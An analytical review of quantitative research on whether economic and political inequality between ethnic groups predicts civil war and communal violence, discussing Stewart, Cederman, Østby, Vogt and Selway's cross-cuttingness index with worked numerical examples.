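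People can think their group is poorer than others without thinking it has been wronged. *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence* (Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, 2024) separated the two beliefs using Afrobarometer data on more than 37,000 people in 18 countries. The survey asked respondents whether their group's economic conditions were better or worse than those of other groups, and asked separately about unfair treatment by the government. People who reported unfair treatment were more likely to support political violence, to say they would use it given the chance, and to say they had used it in the past year. People who thought their group was poorer were no more likely to support violence or be willing to use it, and were less likely to report having used it, which differs slightly from what Stewart's theory would suggest.

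Sakstrup and Bartusevičius suggest that members of a poor group doubt they could win. If so, inequality can give people a reason to fight while also convincing them that fighting is hopeless. But the question about injustice identified the government as the culprit and the one about inequality identified nobody, so the first measured blame as well as unfairness. People who blame the government could be expected to be readier to use force for a political cause. The study also excluded people who named no group or only a national identity, about 19 per cent of respondents in the earlier of its two survey rounds, so it provides little evidence about people for whom the chain breaks at identification. Miodownik and Nir used the later round too, so the two studies are not fully independent.

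The link between group inequality and a sense of injustice may be weaker than the theory assumes. Leipziger and colleagues ran three experiments with 6,200 members of disadvantaged groups in India, South Africa and the United States. They prompted participants to think about inequality either between groups or between individuals, and found only limited evidence that inequality between groups felt more unfair. A short prompt may do little to change how people see an inequality they have lived with all their lives. Still, the researchers registered their plans in advance and used large samples, so the result is a real problem for the claim that people find group inequality especially unjust.

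Fear of becoming poorer may motivate violence more strongly than being poor does. *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence* (Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen, 2022) found in African survey data that people who expected their own economic position to decline were more motivated to take part in violence. Believing they were worse off than other individuals had no such effect. This resembles Stewart's argument that privileged groups fight because they fear losing their position, although the survey asked about people's own prospects, not their group's.

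Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they would accept or do. Organised rebellion also requires leaders, weapons and somewhere to hide, and a group with good reason to be angry may have none of these.

### Ranked systems and the equilibrium of inequality

The most rigid hierarchies may not be the most violent societies, even if they create the strongest sense of injustice. Horowitz's distinction between ranked and unranked systems helps to explain why. In a ranked system, where ethnicity and class coincide, birth limits how far anyone can rise, as in Rwanda under Tutsi rule. The subordinate group therefore mostly lacks its own leaders and money, which every group in an unranked system has.

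In *Ethnic Stratification and the Equilibrium of Inequality*, Vogt (2018) argued that extreme inequality between groups can be stable for this reason. He compared countries worldwide from 1946 to 2009, mainly contrasting colonial settler states, where European settlers or their descendants still ruled at independence, with decolonised states, where power passed to the colonised population. The settler states include most of the Americas, South Africa and Zimbabwe, and the decolonised states include most of Africa and much of Asia. Vogt found that violent ethnic conflict was less common in the settler states, even though they were extremely unequal.

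His explanation is that a stable hierarchy leaves the subordinate group without the organisation or opportunity to challenge the central government. Groups in settler states also tend to share a language and religion, which makes it harder for the subordinate group to act as a separate society. Vogt (2023), in *Response to Critiques and Avenues for Future Research*, adds that subordinate groups in these states often take on the dominant group's political divisions. In Guatemala, the conflict between communism and liberalism also divided indigenous movements. In the decolonised states, groups more often live as separate societies with their own languages and institutions, which gives them a base for rebellion.

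Subordinate groups in ranked systems do protest. Vogt (2013), in *Ethnic Mobilization, Equality and Conflict in Multi-ethnic States*, contrasts Côte d'Ivoire's coup of December 1999 with events in Ecuador a month later, when indigenous organisations and junior army officers overthrew President Jamil Mahuad. An indigenous leader briefly sat in a three-man junta before the military high command restored order, and an indigenous party did well in local elections that May. Only Côte d'Ivoire went on to civil war. Vogt found that ethnic parties and associations in ranked systems helped marginalised groups gain power but increased only peaceful collective action.

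Clarke (2022), in *Violent and Nonviolent Ethnic Resistance*, objects to calling this an equilibrium, because states in the Americas have used a great deal of violence to maintain these hierarchies. Vogt accepts that repression is one of dominant groups' main tools, and that his studies count violence by challengers but not by the state. His result is therefore about who rebels, and does not mean that ranked societies are peaceful.

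Clarke also points to Haiti, Algeria and Ireland, where subordinate groups did fight their colonial rulers. Vogt's definition of a settler state leaves out countries where such a revolt succeeded, because settlers no longer ruled them at independence. This is a serious weakness, since it excludes some of the subordinate groups that proved most capable of fighting. Vogt replies that only fourteen of the decolonised states in his sample, fewer than a quarter, won independence mainly by violence. That makes the exceptions look less typical, but the bias remains. South Africa and Zimbabwe, which do count as settler states, also had armed rebellions against white rule, and in both countries the subordinate group was a large majority.

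The settler states may have had few ethnic rebellions for other reasons. Most became independent long before the decolonised states, so their institutions had more time to stabilise. Vogt answers that they already had fewer major ethnic rebellions in their first years of independence. Some left-wing revolts, as in Guatemala, could also have been ethnic ones, but he got similar results when he counted any civil war in which rebels recruited along ethnic lines. A harder problem is that he measures cultural integration by language and religion. Clarke notes that this makes societies divided mainly by race look integrated almost by definition.

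Vogt's argument conflicts with Langer's classification, which rates the risk of conflict highest in countries where a group is both poor and shut out of power, including apartheid South Africa. The two can be reconciled if exclusion is most likely to lead to rebellion when the excluded group still has the means to fight. Northerners in Côte d'Ivoire had a political party, a former prime minister and experienced army officers when the government turned against them. A group that has been at the bottom for centuries may have a stronger grievance but none of these resources. If so, the risk of rebellion could fall where one group's subordination is nearly complete, rather than rising steadily with inequality.

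## Whether group inequality predicts civil war

If unequal shares lead to war through grievance and organisation, civil wars should break out more often where the gaps between groups are larger, even if many unequal places stay peaceful. The political scientist Walter Barrows made an early test of this in 1976. According to Selway, Barrows used his own judgement to score 32 African countries from 1 to 9 on how far a small group held more than its share of power, wealth and education. The more unequal countries had more communal violence, riots and strikes, but no more coups. Few researchers followed him over the next 25 years, when most of the work concerned inequality between individuals.

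### Null results for inequality between individuals

Fearon and Laitin (2003) and Collier and Hoeffler (2004) compared countries' Gini coefficients and found no link between inequality and the onset of civil war. Collier and Hoeffler also found no link with inequality in landholding. Both pairs concluded that grievances explain little and that wars break out where conditions favour rebels, above all in poor countries with weak states.

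Earlier work had been no more consistent. In 1989, Mark Lichbach reviewed 43 studies of economic inequality and political conflict. Some had found that inequality increased conflict, some that it reduced conflict, and some that the two were unrelated. Others had found that conflict was most common at moderate levels of inequality, and still others that it was least common there. An early version of Collier and Hoeffler's own research, from 1996, found that income inequality made civil war less likely.

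The null result for the Gini coefficient has held up in later data, but only for civil wars as a whole. Buhaug and colleagues found no overall effect in 5,219 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1960 to 2005, but non-ethnic wars were more likely in countries with higher Gini coefficients. A ten-point rise on a scale from 0 to 100 multiplied the odds of such a war by about 1.3. Nearly all of these wars were attempts to take over the central government, so inequality between individuals may matter for class-based revolutions even if not for ethnic rebellions.

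A recent study challenges the null result more directly. Laura Radatz and Jörg Baten published a new measure of inequality in 2025 that covers 193 countries from 1810 to 2010, and AlphaGalileo's *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war* reports that they found a higher risk of civil war in more unequal countries. This reopens the question of whether inequality between individuals predicts civil war, but it does not settle whether inequality between groups does, because a measure of inequality between individuals does not show whether that inequality follows group lines.

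### Evidence from household surveys

Gudrun Østby, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, measured the gaps between groups directly. She used the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask households in developing countries about their schooling and about possessions such as radios, bicycles and refrigerators. *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (Østby 2008) covered 36 countries from 1986 to 2004. She found that conflict was more likely to break out where ethnic groups differed more in education, her measure of social conditions. The evidence that gaps in household possessions predicted conflict was weaker. Inequality between individuals had no statistically significant effect, meaning that any link in the data could easily have arisen by chance.

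An earlier and broader paper, Østby's *Horizontal Inequalities, Political Environment and Civil Conflict* (2006), compared ethnic, religious and regional groups in 55 countries. Inequality was associated with more conflict for all three kinds of group, most reliably for regions. Political exclusion had no separate effect, but regional inequality was linked to a much higher risk of conflict where governments also excluded minorities. This supports Stewart's hypothesis that conflict is most likely when the same people are worse off both politically and economically.

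Østby also found that regional inequality raised the risk more in democracies and semi-democracies than in autocracies. She argues that people in an autocracy may be just as aggrieved but have less opportunity to organise. More surprisingly, the effect was stronger under more inclusive electoral systems, although this result varied with the measure of welfare she used.

Surveys are scarce in countries at war, which limits their use for testing whether group inequality predicts civil war. Østby could calculate group inequality for 61 countries, but six dropped out of the analysis because they had been in conflict throughout the period or because other data were missing. All six (India, Myanmar, Liberia, the Philippines, Sudan and Turkey) had serious internal conflicts in those years.

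### Estimating group wealth from maps

To cover the whole world, Cederman and colleagues estimated each group's wealth in 2011 from maps instead of surveys. They combined three sources:

1. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset lists 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 countries. Experts on each country judged whether a group's representatives had a share of central executive power, such as cabinet posts or senior positions in the army, and updated the answer as it changed.
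2. A companion dataset maps the area where each group lives.
3. G-Econ, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates economic output in 1990 for every cell of a worldwide grid. Each cell is one degree of latitude by one of longitude, or roughly 110 kilometres on each side at the equator.

The researchers laid each settlement area over the grid, added up the output inside it and divided by its population. Where a boundary cut through a cell, they split the cell's output according to where its people lived. The estimates for Yugoslavia put Slovenes and Croats well above the national average and the Albanians of Kosovo near the bottom, which matches what historians and economists knew.

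They then compared each group with its country using the formula

[ln(g/G)]²

where g is the group's output per head, G is the average output per head of all the groups in the country, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero for a group exactly at the average. Taking the logarithm puts a group with half the average as far from it as a group with double the average. Squaring makes both distances positive and gives extra weight to large ones. In Brill, where the average income is 20, Hill people earn 12 on average and score 0.26, while River people earn 28 and score 0.11. Both groups in Arden score zero.

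The outcome was the onset, between 1991 and 2005, of a conflict in which a rebel organisation claimed to fight at least partly for the group and recruited a significant number of its members. The underlying data include any fight with the state that kills at least 25 people in a year, so the conflicts range from the wars in Afghanistan to the 1994 indigenous uprising in southern Mexico. The analysis excluded groups that dominated their government, because they could not rebel against a government they controlled.

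The preferred sample leaves out groups of fewer than 500,000 people, for which the grid is too coarse. It contains 3,967 group-years and 42 onsets, so on average a group had about a 1 per cent chance of entering a new conflict in any year. The coefficient was 1.73 for economic inequality and 1.17 for political exclusion, with controls for national income, the group's relative size, the number of excluded groups, the calendar year and past conflict.

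These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds of conflict. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and for rare events they are almost the same as the chance itself. A group with half the average output scores 0.48 on the formula. Multiplying that by 1.73 gives 0.83, so its odds of conflict are e to the power 0.83, or about 2.3, times those of an otherwise similar group at the average. A group with a third of the average output scores 1.21 and has about 8 times the odds. Exclusion multiplies the odds by about 3.2.

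Cederman and his co-authors also tested whether poverty was more dangerous for excluded groups than for included ones. They found no significant interaction, which means that the two effects seemed to multiply the odds independently. This looks like bad news for Stewart's hypothesis about consistent inequalities, but independent effects on the odds can still produce a very large combined risk. Suppose that a group with average output and a share of power has a 0.3 per cent chance of entering a conflict each year. The coefficients then imply these yearly risks:

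| Group's output per head | Shares power | Excluded from power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Half the average | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| A third of the average | 2.4% | 7.3% |

When a group falls to half the average, its risk rises by 0.4 percentage points if it shares power and by 1.2 points if it is excluded. Leaders of a poor and excluded group would therefore be at war far more often, as Stewart expects, even without any special interaction between poverty and exclusion. With only 42 onsets, the test could also have missed a real interaction.

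The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the researchers included the small groups (6,438 group-years and 52 onsets in total), the coefficient for inequality fell from about 1.7 to 0.67. At the lower figure, a group with half the average wealth has only about 1.4 times the odds of civil war onset of a group at the average, and a group with a third has about 2.2 times the odds. The researchers prefer the higher figure because errors in measuring wealth usually make a real effect look smaller, which is a sensible reason. But the coefficient is about 2.5 times as large when the small groups are left out, so it is not a precise estimate.

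### Better measures of group wealth

The map method cannot distinguish between groups that live side by side, such as the Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. It also depends on official statistics, which are of poor quality in many countries that have civil wars. In Myanmar, the grid showed almost no differences between ethnic groups, despite the well-known poverty of the border regions.

In *Triangulating Horizontal Inequality*, Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015) tried to fix both problems by adding satellite images of night lights, which are brighter where there is more economic activity, and survey data on ethnic groups' incomes. The satellite and grid estimates were only modestly correlated (0.44). The night lights alone showed no strong effect of inequality on conflict, but an equal mix of lights and grid data did show one, as did a mix that relied more on the lights in countries with poor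 statistics. Adding the surveys, and giving them more weight where groups' territories overlapped, left a clear effect for poor groups.

The researchers had a good reason for each step in combining their measures, and the survey data alone also showed a strong effect for poor groups. Both points count against the objection a sceptic could raise, that they kept combining measures until the expected result appeared. When they checked their estimates against the South African census, they found that the estimates understated inequality between the country's racial groups. If that is typical, the true effect of inequality may differ from the estimated one, though the ranking of groups should be about right.

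Further tests in the 2015 study showed that economic inequality increased conflict mostly among groups that were also excluded from power. This agrees with Østby's 2006 result but contradicts the 2011 finding of no interaction between inequality and exclusion. Overall, the evidence leans towards Stewart's hypothesis about consistency, but that hypothesis is less settled than the separate effect of exclusion.

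Not all researchers who use surveys find that gaps between groups affect conflict. John Huber and Laura Mayoral, who supplied much of the survey data for the 2015 study, concluded from their own analysis that inequality within ethnic groups drove conflict.

### Rich groups and poor groups

Because the formula treats rich and poor groups alike, Cederman and colleagues also tested them separately in 2011. Both fought more than groups near the average. The odds of conflict roughly tripled when a poor group went from half to a third of the average, or when a rich group went from double to triple the average. Removing oil income from the estimates strengthened the effect for rich groups, so oil did not seem to explain it.

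Later work casts doubt on the result for rich groups. Buhaug and colleagues compared whole countries, scoring each by its richest and poorest group, and found that a very poor group raised the risk of civil war while a very rich one did not. In the 2015 study, the survey data alone did not show that richer groups fought more. The combined measure did, but its highest scores were for two oil regions, home to the Ijaw in Nigeria and the Bakongo in Angola. The satellites had probably recorded gas flares there, and the people were far from rich. In one version of the analysis, leaving out the Bakongo alone made the effect collapse. Slovenia and Croatia were rich regions that broke away, but they do not seem to represent a general pattern.

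None of this tests Stewart's claim that a privileged group may use force to protect its position. Her main examples, such as the Tutsi in Burundi, controlled the state, and the group-level studies leave out groups that dominate their government. The rich groups in these data, such as the Basques, did not rule.

### Wars over territory and wars over government

Of the 42 onsets in the main 2011 sample, 24 concerned territory, usually a demand for independence or autonomy, and 18 concerned control of the government. When Cederman and colleagues analysed the two types separately, they found the effect of economic inequality only in territorial conflicts. They warned that their method favours this result because it works best for groups with their own homeland.

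Buhaug and his co-authors found a similar split between 1960 and 2005. Countries with a very poor ethnic group had more ethnic wars over territory, while countries that discriminated politically against a large group had more ethnic wars over the government. The yearly risk of a war over the government rose from under 0.3 per cent where discrimination was lowest to 1.3 per cent where it was highest. The split makes strategic sense, because a small, poor people on the edge of a country, like the Chechens in Russia, can hardly hope to capture the capital but might manage to break away, whereas a large group, like black South Africans or the Shia in Iraq under Saddam Hussein, can hope to take over the government.

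Côte d'Ivoire belongs with the second kind, because its 2002 war was over the government and northerners were about a third of the citizens. The statistics therefore better support explaining the war by the exclusion of northern leaders than by the north's poverty.

Another of their results complicates the case for political inclusion. Ethnic groups shared power in government in fewer than a third of the country-years in their data, but more than 60 per cent of the ethnic wars over government broke out under power-sharing. Coalition partners may fight over who leads. Governments may also be more likely to share power where ethnic rivalry is already intense, in which case the rivalry rather than the power-sharing would explain the wars.

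The same researchers fitted two models to data up to 1999 and used them to forecast which of 130 countries would have a new civil war in the next ten years. Of the 26 that did, the model based on the Gini coefficient and ethnic diversity identified 4, with 10 false alarms. The model based on group inequality identified 8, with 9 false alarms. That is a real improvement, but the model still missed 18 of the 26 countries.

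### Whether the inequality causes the wars

Poor and excluded groups could fight more often for reasons other than inequality. The thousands of group-years also contain little independent evidence. Six of the 42 onsets in the 2011 study took place in Afghanistan, where Tajik, Uzbek, Hazara and Pashtun organisations were all fighting in what most people would call one long war. The wealth estimates come from a single year, so each group's relative wealth stays the same throughout the study. The analysis can compare richer groups with poorer ones, but it cannot show what happens when a group becomes poorer, so it does not test Stewart's hypothesis that widening gaps are dangerous.

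The researchers defend measuring inequality in only one year by arguing that gaps between groups change slowly. The Albanians of Kosovo, for example, were the poorest group in Yugoslavia in the 1950s and still were in the 1970s. As a check, the researchers replaced the yearly data with a single observation for each of 286 groups, recording only whether the group entered a conflict between 1992 and 2005. The effect of inequality became somewhat larger, while exclusion was no longer significant, perhaps because a single observation cannot show groups gaining or losing power.

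War also makes people poor. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth*, a 2025 study of Yugoslavia's regions, found that the wars of the 1990s did large and lasting economic damage, much more in some regions than in others. A group that fought in the 1970s might therefore have been poor in 1990 because of that war, and then have fought again for the same reasons as before. When Cederman and his co-authors removed every group that was at war in 1990, the coefficient for inequality hardly changed. This is reassuring, but it does not deal with wars that had ended before 1990. Extending the analysis back to 1946 gave a significant but much smaller effect, and this evidence is weaker because it uses wealth in 1990 to explain wars decades earlier.

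Remoteness may also account for some of the apparent effect of poverty. A mountainous region far from the capital is likely to be poor, and it is also a good place for rebels to hide. The main models of 2011 control for national income but not for terrain or distance from the capital. Remoteness would also help explain why the effect appears in territorial wars, which tend to start in border regions.

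Studying rainfall can avoid several of these problems, because neither rebels nor governments can control it. Where most people live by farming, a dry season in one group's homeland makes that group poorer relative to others for reasons unrelated to past wars. Andrea Guariso and Thorsten Rogall, in *Rainfall Inequality, Political Power, and Ethnic Conflict in Africa* (2017), compared growing-season rainfall across the homelands of African ethnic groups. They found that groups were more likely to fight when they had received less rain than the group in power. The effect was strongest among groups that had recently lost power, and groups that shared power did not show it.

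This is probably the best evidence that economic inequality between groups can cause conflict, and it again points to a combination with political exclusion. But a bad season is a sudden loss, which may work differently from the lasting gaps that Stewart describes. For example, it may leave young men without farm work and so easier to recruit.

The main worry about the evidence on political exclusion is that rulers choose whom to exclude. Exclusion will look more dangerous than it is if they shut out the groups they think most likely to rebel, and less dangerous if they buy off those groups with cabinet posts. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examined the order of events in 15 major civil wars that began after the Cold War, all involving excluded groups. In nine of them, members of the group had protested against their exclusion before the war,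 and their governments had either responded with indiscriminate repression or switched between concessions and refusal. In the other six, fighting came first and led to the group's exclusion.

Six exceptions in 15 cases is a lot for a theory in which exclusion comes first. The other nine cases show the full sequence of exclusion, grievance, protest and war, which the statistical studies could only assume. The study covered only wars that happened, so it cannot show how often excluded groups stay at peace.

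### Comparisons with relatives across the border

People may also compare themselves with members of their own ethnic group in other countries. The Kachin of northern Myanmar have kin in China called the Jingpo, whose towns have grown visibly richer since the border opened to trade in 1988. Mongols in China's Inner Mongolia, by contrast, can compare their region with the much poorer country of Mongolia, and they have not mobilised for autonomy as Tibetans and Uighurs have.

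Chen, Beardsley and Weidmann (2025), in *The Grass is Always Greener on the Other Side*, tested whether such comparisons matter, using night lights to estimate the yearly wealth of 349 groups in 126 countries from 1992 to 2020. Many groups have kin in several countries, so the researchers compared each group separately with its nearest, richest, poorest and median kin group. In their main models, being richer or poorer than any of these kin groups had no significant effect on the onset of conflict. But groups that were better off than their nearest, richest or median kin spent fewer years in conflict. Being poorer than one's kin did not clearly make conflict more likely, except in wars over territory.

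Contentment seems to matter more here than resentment, whereas grievance theory would predict the opposite, with envy of richer kin having most of the effect. For years in conflict, the causation could also be reversed, because a group at war is likely to become poorer while its kin across the border do not.

The study also partly tests the earlier findings on inequality within countries, because it controlled for each group's wealth relative to the national average. That measure had no significant effect, while exclusion from power roughly doubled the odds of onset. The 2011 result could still hold. Chen and his co-authors did not square the measure, so it would miss a pattern in which both rich and poor groups fight more, and they relied on night lights alone, which had shown no strong effect in 2015 either. Even so, the effect of political exclusion is more consistent across datasets and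 periods than that of economic inequality.

### What Selway's review covered

When Selway reviewed the field in August 2017, there were 51 statistical studies of horizontal inequality and conflict, 28 of them on civil wars and similar conflicts with the state. The only finding he considered secure was the link between horizontal inequality and the onset of civil war. This link appeared consistently in studies comparing countries, whether they measured inequality for groups, regions or whole countries. Many of these studies use the same lists of conflicts and ethnic groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

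There is much less evidence on what happens after a war starts. Two studies found that more people died in civil wars where inequality was greater, and a third, limited to federal states, found no such effect. None had looked at how long wars last. Selway also complains that researchers often choose a unit of analysis without explaining why people would care about it. Studies of Nepal's civil war found that inequality was associated with more violence whether they compared villages or districts, which leaves it unclear whether people resented the next village, the next district or a different ethnic group.

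Results on communal violence also conflict outside Indonesia. Three studies linked riots and urban disorder to greater inequality between groups, but two studies of communal violence in Africa disagreed with each other. Hanne Fjelde and Gudrun Østby found more violence where ethnic groups differed more in education and household possessions, while Clionadh Raleigh found less where political inequality was greater.

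None of the 51 studies measured inequality in cultural status, so Stewart's hypothesis about it still depended on case studies such as that of Côte d'Ivoire.

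## Whether inequality is more dangerous when social divisions overlap

In Côte d'Ivoire, northerners were poorer than most southerners, lived in a different part of the country and were far more likely to be Muslim. Any of these differences could have helped turn grievance into rebellion. Most of the statistical studies of group inequality measured only gaps in wealth or power. They therefore did not distinguish a poor group that lives among its neighbours and shares their religion from an equally poor group that lives apart and has a different religion. Distinguishing them requires a measure of how far social divisions overlap.

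### Measuring overlap

Selway built such a measure and called it cross-cuttingness. For any two cleavages, it is

1 − √(χ² / (n·m))

where n is the number of people surveyed and m is one less than the number of groups on whichever cleavage has fewer groups. The remaining symbol, χ² or chi-squared, compares the survey with what it would show if the two cleavages had nothing to do with each other. For every combination of groups, such as Tamil and Hindu, one takes the number of people observed (O) and the number expected (E), works out (O − E)²/E, and adds up the results.

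Selway illustrated the idea with two imaginary societies, Saturn and Jupiter. In both, half the people are Blue and half are Green, and half follow the religion Alpha and half follow Beta. If religion were unrelated to ethnicity, a survey of 100 people would include 25 from each of the four combinations. In Saturn, however, all the Blues follow Alpha and all the Greens follow Beta, so the survey includes 50 Blue Alphas, 50 Green Betas and nobody else. All four counts differ from the expected number by 25, so each adds 25²/25, or 25, to χ², which totals 100. Since n is 100 and m is 1, the index is 1 − √(100/100), or 0. In Jupiter, half of each ethnic group follows each religion, so every combination has the expected 25 people, χ² is 0 and the index is 1.

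A measure that only counted combinations would rank the two societies' risk of conflict in the wrong order. The chance that two random people belong to different combinations is 0.75 in Jupiter and 0.5 in Saturn, so Jupiter would look more prone to conflict, as diversity indices are usually read.

Switzerland scores 0.70 for language and religion, based on a 1996 survey of 1,088 people. German and French speakers both include many Protestants and many Catholics, but 185 of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic, which Selway says lowers the score. His table also shows that very small groups can distort the index. Seven respondents who spoke none of the main languages (one Hindu, three Muslims and three Orthodox Christians) account for about 44 per cent of χ², more than all the Italian speakers do. The expected counts for such rare combinations are tiny, so even one person is a large deviation.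 Selway kept every category that a survey recorded, however small. Where a country had several surveys, he averaged their scores, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

The index also treats all cleavages as equally important to people and all groups on a cleavage as equally different from one another, and it handles only two cleavages at a time. Its coverage is thinnest for the countries that matter most here, those that had wars. Selway had data for only 37 of the 61 countries where civil or ethnic wars broke out between 1946 and 2008.

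### Overlap and the size of the gap

As the example of Brill showed, the overlap between ethnicity and income is not the same as the gap between group averages. Three more invented countries, each with 50 Hill people and 50 River people, show how far Selway's index can depart from that gap:

| | Hill people | River people | Gap between averages | Cross-cuttingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 45 earn 10, 5 earn 30 | 5 earn 10, 45 earn 30 | 16 | 0.2 |
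| Calder | 50 earn 19 | 50 earn 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Doune | 50 earn 12 | 45 earn 12, 5 earn 172 | 16 | 0.77 |
| Elmet | 50 earn 20 | 25 earn 10, 25 earn 30 | 0 | 0 |

In Calder, ethnicity predicts income perfectly, but the difference is too small for anyone to care about. Doune has the same group averages as Brill, 12 and 28, only because of five very rich River people. The other 45 River people are exactly as poor as the Hill people, so it would be hard to persuade anyone that River people in general live well. In Elmet, all Hill people have middle incomes and all River people have high or low ones. The index counts ethnicity and income there as fully reinforcing, even though neither group is richer on average, because the formula treats income classes only as labels, without regard to their order or the distance between them.

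Cederman and colleagues measured the gap, while the studies that use Selway's index measured the overlap. Few real countries resemble Elmet, so the two kinds of study probably identify many of the same countries. But a finding about the gap does not automatically confirm a finding about the overlap, or the reverse.

### Overlap and civil war

If overlap is dangerous only because it makes one group poor, the overlap between ethnicity and religion should not matter. Selway (2011), in *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, measured that overlap with an index that left out income. He found that it had a significant effect on the onset of civil war once he allowed the effect to depend on how ethnically diverse the country was. This condition makes sense because, where 98 per cent of people belong to one ethnic group, it hardly matters for the risk of ethnic war whether the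 other 2 per cent have their own religion. Measures of ethnic or religious diversity alone did not predict war in his models, in line with Fearon and Laitin's earlier result.

This is some evidence that overlap can matter apart from inequality, but it is not conclusive. Selway controlled for national income but, as far as his description of the models shows, not for the gap between ethnic groups. If groups with their own religion also tend to be poorer or less powerful, the apparent effect of overlap could be an effect of inequality. He also acknowledges that ethnicity and religion are almost inseparable in some countries, such as Malaysia. A low score there may mean that he counted one division twice, rather than that two divisions coincide.

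Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, measured how far class, region and religion each cut across ethnicity in 102 countries. Using three separate lists of conflicts, they found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where all three cut across ethnicity. According to Selway's later review, inequality between ethnic groups was linked to more civil war, and the link was especially strong where the groups also lived in separate regions and followed different religions.

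They explain this by what rebel leaders need, and propose that cross-cutting divisions make their work harder in three ways.

1. Fewer people identify with the cause. When almost every Hill person is poor, a recruiter who says that Hill people are held down is describing what his listeners see every day. When half of them are comfortable, many will not recognise the description, and some will feel closer to River people of their own class. They may then organise by class instead, a possibility that Siroky and Hechter, in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, examine.
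2. Leaders have less social control. A group that lives in one region can watch its members and punish those who refuse to join, for example by shunning them. This helps to solve the free-rider problem. Rebels can also find recruits and hide from the army more easily among their own people.
3. Communication within the group is worse. News, plans and warnings travel quickly among people who live close together, and more slowly among people scattered across a country.

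Only the first of these depends on inequality. A group that lives apart could watch its members and pass on messages just as well if it were rich. Gubler and colleagues summarise a related argument by the political scientist Monica Toft, which also has nothing to do with income. She argues that a group that already occupies the land it wants is more likely to believe that it can win and that the land is rightfully its own.

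The "twelve times" figure compares societies that differ in class, regional and religious overlap all at once, so it does not measure the effect of inequality. If the three effects multiply and are equal, each changes the risk by a factor of about 2.3 (2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3 ≈ 12). But class overlap could also account for a factor of 6, with region and religion contributing about 1.4 each, or for a factor of only 1.2, with the other two contributing about 3.2 each. All three versions give the same total, and in the last one inequality hardly matters. If the overlaps strengthen one another, as Selway's review suggests, there may be no single answer to how much each contributes.

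The figure may also overstate the effect of overlap because war itself separates people. When a war drives members of each group out of the other's towns, ethnicity and region will be more closely aligned in a survey taken afterwards than they were before. Most of Selway's surveys date from the 1980s or later, after many of the civil wars since 1945 had begun. He found that the overlap between ethnicity and religion changed little in countries with repeated surveys. This is reassuring about religion but much less so about region, because war leads few people to convert but can force many to move.

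Researchers also disagree about which cultural division is the most dangerous. Oxford Research Group's *Language Religion and Ethnic Civil Wars* reports that divisions of language lead to armed conflict disproportionately more often than divisions of religion, citing South Sudan, Burma and Turkey. Toft has since questioned those findings and presented new data that suggest a rise in religious civil wars. In *Getting Religion Wrong*, Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) reject several of her claims and ask what to compare religious divisions with when judging how dangerous they are. If language matters more, Selway's 2011 result could partly reflect how often his ethnic groups are language groups.

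### Lasting divisions and sudden shocks

Overlap between social divisions changes slowly, so it does not explain well why a war starts when it does. In Sri Lanka, ethnicity and religion had coincided for centuries before war broke out in 1983. One theory of ethnic civil war therefore has two stages. In the first, an overlap between ethnic and material divisions encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", which creates the potential for war. That potential can last for decades without fighting. In the second, a shock such as an economic decline or a change to a worse regime turns the tension into organised violence. The same shock should do less damage in a country without deep divisions, or one where the divisions cut across each other.

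Côte d'Ivoire fits this account well. Its divisions were old, but war came only after a collapse in export prices, the death of the first president and a coup. The account also combines the two rival explanations of civil war, since grievances can build up in the first stage and opportunities can arise in the second.

The theory's weakness is that shocks are common. Nearly every poor country has had a recession or an irregular change of government within a few years of any given date, so a historian who looks for a shock before a war will usually find one. A fair test would compare many countries that suffered similar shocks, rather than a few well-chosen cases, to see whether those with reinforcing divisions went to war more often.

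*A Two-Stage Approach to Civil Conflict* divides the process differently, into the start of a political dispute and its escalation into armed violence. Political inequality between groups was clearly related to whether disputes started, but not clearly related to whether they turned violent. Other conditions, such as flows of refugees, predicted which disputes turned violent. These findings support the general idea that group inequality and whatever sets off the fighting play separate roles, though they don't test overlap directly. The findings also suggest one reason why so many unequal countries have bitter politics but no civil war.

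### Muslims and Christians in Indonesia

Gubler and Selway's result led them to think the same overlaps might affect riots differently, and they tested this in Indonesia with Ashutosh Varshney. After the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, the country had both kinds of violence on a similar scale. Of the estimated 15,604 people who died in the violence between 1998 and 2003, about 43 per cent died in the separatist insurgencies in Aceh and Papua, and about 40 per cent in violence between religious groups.

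Gubler and colleagues used a database that the World Bank and the Indonesian government had compiled from more than 120 local news sources and other records. It covers 15 provinces with just over half of the country's population, including some that had been peaceful. These provinces contain 216 districts, but the researchers entered a district twice if it split during the study period, 1997 to 2014, which produced 246 cases. For each case, they counted "sparks", which were incidents between Muslims and Christians ranging from a quarrel over a mixed couple to a full-scale riot. They also counted deaths to measure how large the violence became.

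They then used household surveys to calculate two versions of Selway's index for each district. The first measures how far religion cuts across wealth, and is high where Muslims and Christians are spread similarly from poor to rich. The second measures how far religion cuts across place of residence, and is high where the two communities live in the same villages and neighbourhoods. They compared districts only with others in the same province and took account of religious diversity.

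| | Sparks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims and Christians more alike in wealth | No effect | Many more |
| More mixed neighbourhoods, urban districts | More | More |
| More mixed villages, rural districts | No clear effect | Little effect |

The result for wealth contradicts the usual expectation about group inequality, because districts where the two communities were economically similar had more deaths. In their introduction, Gubler and his co-authors describe this as a rise in both the likelihood and the size of riots, but their main results support only the rise in size, because economic similarity made no difference to the number of sparks.

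The size of the effect is very uncertain. The paper states that a rise of 0.2 in the wealth index was associated with 7.6 times as many deaths, but its reported coefficient of 13.9 implies about 16 times as many. The same coefficient implies that a district at the top of the scale would have about a million times as many deaths as one at the bottom. A difference that large is impossible, so the coefficient is best read only as a sign that the relationship was positive.

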